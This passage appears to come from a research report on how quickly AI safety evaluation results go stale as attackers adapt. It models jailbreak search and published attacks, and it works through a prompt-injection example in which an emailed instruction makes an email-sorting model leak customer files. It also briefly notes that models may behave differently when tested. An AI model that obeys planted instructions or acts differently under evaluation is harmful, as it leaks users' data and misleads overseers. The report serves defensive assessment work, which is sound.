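Forecasts have also lagged behind AI progress. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC judged it unlikely that anyone would develop fully automated, advanced attacks by 2027 and expected skilled people to stay involved. On 1 December 2026 it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise the UK AI Security Institute has built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) adds that the institute hadn't planted a flaw for the models to find. An exercise isn't a real attack, so the forecast may still turn out to be right, but it now looks much less certain.

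Defenders benefit from some of the same tools. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. These repairs help only if someone installs them. For a hosted model, the gains to attackers and defenders could roughly cancel out, but if nobody updates a system, only attackers gain, and its evaluation results should go out of date faster than a forecast based on knowledge alone would suggest.

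### The assumptions side by side

| Assumption | The Zero | AI systems in 2026 | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system stays fixed | Roughly true, because weak engines limited changes | False for hosted models, true for copies of open weights | Slower decay if the developer keeps repairing, but any update can end the result; no recovery for old copies |
| Trials are costly | True, since pilots died | Mostly false, though hosts can raise the cost | Faster |
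| Lessons spread slowly | True, since pilots needed practice | False for identical models, uncertain between different ones | Faster, though repairs to hosted models also spread fast |
| Weaknesses are few and lasting | True | False | Decline in steps, with no known end |
| The system's strength is constant | Nearly true | False, since better tools and prompting get more from the same weights | Reversed for findings of low capability |
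| The system behaves the same when tested | True | Doubtful, especially for the newest models | Correct the first figure, not the rate of decay |
| Opponents change only in knowledge | False | False | Faster for systems that nobody updates |

The AI deployment closest to the Zero is an open-weight model that many organisations run inside their own products and seldom update. One example is a downloaded model that sorts a company's email, including messages from strangers. The model stays the same for long periods, attackers encounter it repeatedly in different products, and they can exploit a weakness found in one product in the others. They can also practise on a copy, as the Navy did with Koga's aircraft, but the attackers' copy is in perfect condition. Even in this case, each attempt takes far less time and risk than it did for pilots, so the model's evaluation results should fall sooner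 than the Zero's kill ratio did.

A leading hosted model is much less like the Zero, because its developer can change the filters in days and replace the model in months. The comparison fits worst when attackers run an open model themselves. They are using the model rather than trying to defeat it, so the result that matters is how much they can get it to do.

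## Forecasting how long a result will hold and when to test again

Nobody has enough data to give a particular kind of AI test result a fixed lifetime, such as eight months. But an assessor can still decide when to test again by stating which opponents the result covers and how likely they are to have adapted enough by a given date that it no longer holds. That likelihood depends on how the opponents learn. Opponents may adopt a tactic one by one, they may still be searching for a first weakness, or somebody may publish an attack that anyone can copy. Each case needs its own simple model.

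### A tactic that spreads

Suppose that some Allied pilots have had training in how to fight Zeros and the rest haven't. (These figures are invented.) In a set of fights against untrained pilots, Zeros shoot down 12 aircraft and lose 1. In the same number of fights against trained pilots, they shoot down 5 and lose 5. If f is the share of fights that are against trained pilots, the Zero's kill ratio is

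(12(1 − f) + 5f) ÷ ((1 − f) + 5f)

| Fights against trained pilots | Aircraft shot down | Zeros lost | Zero's kill ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| 25% | 10.25 | 2 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 75% | 6.75 | 4 | 1.7 |
| 100% | 5 | 5 | 1 |

More than 60% of the fall in the kill ratio comes in the first quarter of the training, and the ratio has already halved when only 19% of fights are against trained pilots. Losses rise steadily, by one for each row of the table, but the ratio falls fastest early because Zeros lose so few aircraft at the start that one more loss doubles the total.

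Unlike a kill ratio, an attack success rate changes linearly with f. If attackers succeed 1% of the time without a certain trick and 50% of the time with it, the overall rate rises by 4.9 percentage points for every 10 points added to f. The same results look more dramatic as a ratio of failed attacks to successful ones, which falls from 99 to 1 when f is zero to 16 to 1 when f is 10%. A comparison of the Zero's decline with a safeguard's should therefore express both as ratios or both as rates.

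The variable f counts fights, not people. If only 2% of attackers know the trick but each makes 50 times as many attempts as an ordinary attacker, about half of all attempts will use it.

A forecast also needs an estimate of how f changes over time. Knowledge often spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once most people have it. A common model of this multiplies the odds of meeting a trained opponent, f ÷ (1 − f), by a constant factor each period. If f starts at 1% and the odds double every month, the kill ratio in the example is still about 10 after two months. It falls to 6 after 4.6 months and 2.8 after 6.6. A test in the second month would give little warning of the drop.

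This model suits tactics that each opponent has to practise, like the weave, and results that average over many opponents. It also fits the gradual decline of Piet and colleagues' frozen jailbreak detector. It is less useful for a system like KataGo, whose average hid its losses to a few informed opponents. If one successful attack could do serious harm, the assessor needs to know the success rate of informed attackers, however rare they are.

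### A search for the first weakness

If nobody has found a working attack yet, the forecast is about how long the search will take. Suppose an attacker makes N tries, and each has the same independent chance p of success. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, this comes to 63% rather than 100%, because some attackers would succeed two or three times in 1,000 tries and others not at all. An attacker would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of success.

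A tester can use the same formula in reverse. If N independent tries all fail, then with 95% confidence p is below about 3 ÷ N. After 200 failures, p could still be as high as 1.5%, and at that rate an attacker who made 2,000 tries would succeed about 30 times. A clean result is good evidence only about attackers who make about as many tries as the tester did, and weak evidence about those who make ten times as many.

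Real tries aren't independent, for several reasons that don't all push the same way:

- Some targets are harder than others. Suppose half of them are impossible to attack and the other half have p = 0.002. A single try still succeeds 0.1% of the time on average, but 1,000 tries succeed against only 43% of targets, and no number of tries can get past 50%. The success rates by number of attempts for Claude Opus 4.6 had this kind of shape.
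- Attackers learn from their failures. If p climbs steadily from 0.001 to 0.002 over the 1,000 tries, the chance of success rises from 63% to 78%.
- Many tries are nearly the same. A thousand rewordings of a bad idea may be worth little more than one try.
- The developer may notice. An attacker whose account lasts for only 100 tries has a 10% chance at p = 0.001, unless he can open another account.

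An assessor who has success rates for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tries should still be wary of extending the curve far beyond 1,000.

To turn tries into dates, the assessor has to estimate how many tries all attackers combined make in a month. If they make 10,000 and p is 0.00001, there is an even chance that somebody succeeds within about seven months. If new software lets them make 100 times as many, the time falls to about two days. The safeguard is the same in both cases, so it makes sense to record a result in tries or hours of work and convert it to a date separately.

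### An attack that somebody publishes

Once a working attack is public, the success rate jumps. Suppose attacks on a model succeed 2% of the time now and would succeed 60% of the time if a good method became public, and that the chance of this happening is 10% each month. After six months there is a 47% chance that it has happened, so the average forecast is

0.53 × 2% + 0.47 × 60% = 29%

But the rate will be either 2% or 60%, so a forecast of 29% is certain to be wrong. A better forecast gives both figures and the chance of each.

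This forecasting model fits open-weight models best, because a developer can repair a hosted one. If somebody publishes a new attack on a hosted model every 30 days and the developer takes 3 days to stop it, the model is exposed about a tenth of the time. A test on a random day would probably miss those days, so the tester should also measure how long repairs take.

A long search can also end in a published attack, as it did with KataGo, so an assessor may need the search model until the attack is published and this one afterwards.

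### The quiet period after a software release

Software security has a much longer record of such searches than AI does. Engineers have long known that users report ordinary bugs fastest just after a release, and more slowly once the easy ones have gone. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, checked whether this is also true of flaws that attackers can exploit. They studied 700 releases of 38 popular programs, including operating systems and web browsers, and more than 30,000 exploitable flaws that became public between 1999 and early 2008. For each release they calculated

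honeymoon ratio = days from release to first public flaw ÷ days from first flaw to second

If exploitable flaws followed the pattern of ordinary bugs, the wait for a release's first flaw would usually be shorter than the wait from the first to the second. It was longer for 62% of releases. The median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54, and 1.8 for major releases. The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days, though it ranged from one day to more than three years. At the median ratio, a release that went 110 days before its first flaw would have its second 71 days later.

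Clark and colleagues think the delay comes from attackers needing time to learn the program. Their best evidence comes from old code. Of the first flaws found in a release, 77% were also present in earlier versions, so they can't have been easy to find. The honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high when the first flaw was in new code as when it was in old code, as one would expect if attackers already knew the old code. But Clark and colleagues didn't test other explanations. For example, the discovery of the first flaw may attract more attackers.

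The effect is also smaller than it first appears. If flaws turned up at random at a constant rate, the first wait would be the longer one in half of all releases, so 62% is a moderate excess. In two of the years studied, the share was only 49% and 50%. One flaw can also be the first for several releases, so the 700 releases provide fewer than 700 independent observations. The median for all releases is also puzzling. It should lie between the medians for open-source programs (1.23) and closed-source ones (1.48), or very close to them, but it is 1.54.

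In 21% of cases, a release had no quiet period because an attack that already worked on an older version also worked on the new one. When Clark and colleagues included these cases, the median wait dropped from 110 days to 83 and the median ratio dropped to 1.0. AI developers can easily avoid the equivalent mistake by testing each new model, before release, against every known attack on the previous one.

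The quiet period can make a new AI model seem safer than its predecessor simply because people have had less time to attack it. A claim that Microsoft's improved methods for writing secure software had cut the number of flaws by 45% had the same problem. It was based on the 66 flaws people found in Windows Vista during its first year and the 119 they found over the same period in Windows XP, which was then six years old. In XP's own first year, people had found only 28. That count removes the evidence that Vista was better, though it doesn't prove Vista was worse, because more people may have been looking for flaws by the time Vista came out. A fair comparison of two AI models gives the same attackers the same amount of time with each.

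These figures suggest that an assessor shouldn't take three months without a known successful attack after a release as a sign of strength, and should expect the second successful attack to take less time than the first. They can't directly predict how long an AI result will hold, because the software is nearly 20 years old and its attackers had no AI to help them. A flaw also counted only when it became public, and somebody may have been secretly using it for months by then.

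### The progress curve

A study of a very different contest looked at what happens after the first few successes. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, listed the days on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier in each province of Afghanistan and Iraq. They fitted the gaps between those days to a formula that engineers use to describe how factory workers speed up with practice:

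τₙ = τ₁ × n⁻ᵇ

Here τ₁ is the first gap, τₙ is the nth, and b measures how quickly the gaps shrink. If b is 0.5 and the first gap is 100 days, the fourth is 50 days and the 25th is 20 days. If b is zero, the gaps stay the same, and if it is negative, they get longer.

The values of b for the provinces were scattered around 0.5, which Johnson and colleagues explain as a race between the insurgents and the military. After each fatal day, the insurgents' lead is equally likely to grow or shrink by one step, so after n fatal days its typical size is √n steps. If attacks become more frequent in proportion to the lead, the gaps between fatal days shrink in proportion to 1 ÷ √n, which gives b = 0.5. If the military never adapted, the lead would grow at every step and b would be 1, while b would be about 0 if the military matched every advance.

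They also found that provinces with a long first gap tended to speed up more:

b = 0.91 log₁₀ τ₁ − 1.25

The fit was close, with an R² of 0.9 (1 would be perfect), and the first gap alone is enough to forecast later ones. A first gap of 100 days gives b = 0.57, so the tenth gap should be about 27 days. Such forecasts were surprisingly accurate for several Afghan provinces, sometimes years ahead, and even the worst had the right order of magnitude.

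Part of this regularity may come from the fitting method. Substituting the second formula into the first gives a gap of about 24 days near the 12th or 13th fatal day, whatever the first gap was, which implies that all the provinces had similar gaps by then. If they did, random error alone would produce much the same relation between b and τ₁, because a fitted curve that starts too high has to fall too steeply to pass through the middle of the data.

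Other critics objected to the data. *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, points out that the study used about 440 fatal bomb attacks in Afghanistan, when the military had recorded at least 21,000 bombs that exploded or were found first. The study therefore covered about 2% of the bombs in Afghanistan, and a smaller share in Iraq. Johnson and colleagues had left out non-fatal attacks because these happened almost every day, so the gaps between them had no room to shrink. That is reasonable, but it means the curve describes only a small and unusual part of the fighting. The post also objects that the study ignores civilians, whose support both sides were competing for, and dismisses rival explanations without properly testing them.

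Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist who had studied similar data, suggested one such explanation in Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice*, which is that an insurgent group's size, not its learning, determines how often it attacks. AI evaluators face the same problem. If ten people try to break a model in January and 100 try in June, successful attacks will come about ten times as often even if nobody has learned anything. Measuring the gaps between successful attacks in hours of attackers' work instead of days would remove most of that error.

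The trend can also reverse. In Iraq, the gaps began to lengthen around the time the United States sent more troops, even though more troops meant more targets. When a trend broke, Johnson and colleagues could make accurate forecasts again by restarting the count. An assessor should do the same after a major repair, because the earlier gaps come from a different system.

Neil Johnson, the physicist who led the study, later discussed the pattern alongside cyber conflict in *Escalation, timing and severity of insurgent and terrorist events* (2011). But he told Scientific American that it doesn't hold when opposing armies line up for battle at set times, so it is a doubtful guide to the Zero's carrier battles. It is probably a better guide to attackers who choose when to strike, as most attackers of AI systems do, though nobody has shown that it holds for attacks on AI systems.

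### Setting an expiry date

These models and patterns lead to a procedure of six steps.

1. Name the opponent.
2. State what access and how much effort the result covers.
3. Choose the model that fits how this opponent learns.
4. Give a range, with the chance of each outcome.
5. Set an expiry date.
6. List the events that would end the result sooner.

An insurance company, for example, might download an open-weight model to sort its email and look up customers' files. A stranger might then send an email with an instruction planted for the model and get someone else's file in reply.

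The opponents are criminals who want files to sell. The company decides not to cover attacks by its own staff or foreign intelligence services, and writes that down. The criminals can download the same model and practise on it, but they can't see the company's instructions to the model. They can send about 20 emails before somebody notices.

The company hires two testers and gives them the same access and ten working days. They get a file out in 2 of 40 scenarios, or 5%. With so few scenarios, the 95% range runs from 0.6% to 17%.

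Nobody has published a working attack on this model, but once somebody does, it should work on every copy. The company therefore needs the search model until then and the publication model afterwards. To estimate how often a published attack would succeed, it tests the previous version against the attacks now public for it, and 18 of 40 succeed. The company forecasts a success rate of 0.6% to 17% before publication and roughly 30% to 60% after it.

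The company then has to estimate when publication will happen. The developer's last five models went 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10 months before somebody published an attack on them. That is 5 attacks in 27 months, a rate λ of 0.185 a month. If the rate is constant, the chance of a published attack within t months is

1 − e^(−λt)

which gives 17% after one month, 43% after three and 67% after six. Five cases are very few, and attackers have better tools now, so the company also works out the figures for twice the rate. The chance after one month is then 31%.

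The company will accept a 20% chance that its result is out of date without its knowing. The chance reaches 20% after 37 days at the first rate and 18 days at the second, so the company sets the expiry date at 18 days.

Costs give another way to choose the interval T. Suppose a check costs c and every month of undetected exposure costs L. An attack that appears between two checks goes unnoticed for T ÷ 2 on average, so as long as λT is small, the monthly cost is about

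c ÷ T + λLT ÷ 2

and this is lowest when

T = √(2c ÷ λL)

With c = $5,000 and L = $100,000, the best interval is 22 days at the first rate and 16 at the second, close to the date the company has already chosen. The best interval grows with the square root of the cost of a check, so a check that costs a quarter as much should happen twice as often.

Every 18 days, the company's own staff can look for newly published attacks and run them on the model. If none works, they can extend the result for another 18 days without rehiring the testers. After three months the company brings the testers back whatever the checks show, because attackers may have found something they haven't published, and the software record suggests that attackers get faster as they become familiar with a system.

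Some events end the result at once:

- Somebody publishes an attack that works on this model or on another version of the same weights.
- The company changes the model, its instructions or its filters.
- The company lets the model do something new, such as approve payments.
- New software makes attempts much cheaper.
- A planted instruction gets a file out, or nearly does.

A finding that a model is too weak to do something dangerous needs a different calculation, because better tools can raise a model's performance even when the model itself doesn't change. Suppose the model scores 40 on a test, 60 would be dangerous, and new tools have been raising the scores of similar models by 4 points a month. The finding should hold for five months, or two and a half if scores rise twice as fast. It should expire early if tools suddenly improve, just as the other kind of result should expire when an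 attack is published.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models. They can show that they are meeting those duties by following a voluntary code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter, according to an encyclopedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

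According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a company to carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market and again before it updates the model report it sends to regulators. Between these assessments, the company runs lighter tests at "trigger points", which it chooses and must justify. These can depend on the time since the last test, how many people have access, or what the model can do, among other things.

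The company must also review its whole safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has good reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. One of the code's examples of such a reason is that safeguards "have become or are likely to become materially less effective". This is close to what this report means by decay, and "are likely to" means that a company shouldn't wait for an incident to review its framework.

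The lighter tests could be a weak point. The code exempts them from its detailed standards for evaluations and gives automated evaluations as an example, so a company might run only a static test at each trigger point. The code also allows an automated adaptive test, which would be far more useful. A new full assessment needn't repeat parts of the old one that are "still appropriate", and an expiry date on each result would make it much easier to judge which parts those are.

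The code may also go out of date. In a statement under *AI Act Documents* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, people who helped draft the safety chapter asked the Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years. Two years is a long time given how quickly AI attacks change, but the code mostly sets out procedures, which should last longer than test results.

Anthropic's own rules have a shorter cycle. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its public models and some internal ones. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August, so the next is due by February 2027.

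A report may describe the situation as it was up to 30 days before publication. Just before the next report appears, the latest published information could therefore be about seven months old. Half of the software releases had a public flaw within 110 days, which is much sooner.

The policy requires a separate analysis between reports when Anthropic publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It also requires Anthropic to publish one within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Both requirements concern new models, so neither covers a new attack on an old one. Anthropic does promise in the policy to test continually for jailbreaks through bug bounties and other methods, but it says it can't guarantee results against "continually adaptive attackers".

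Testing more often can make each test worse. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened its policy's interval between evaluations from three months to six because it concluded that a strict three-month limit would lead to rushed work (Anthropic, 2026). One round had finished three days late, and the extra time had let the teams get more out of the model. Some earlier evaluations had also left out basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best. A rushed test that leaves out such techniques could make a model look weaker than it is, so a longer interval may have been the better choice, as long as quick checks continued in between.

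Automation may reduce this conflict. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties run from April to September on its biological weapons filters. If the system also costs little to run, the cost formula suggests that Anthropic should use it much more often than twice a year. But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that roadmap goals like this one are not hard commitments.

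On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). During the pause, a new public release is unlikely to trigger a fresh analysis, but attackers can keep studying the models already released. Adding published attacks on existing models to the list of triggers would close that gap.
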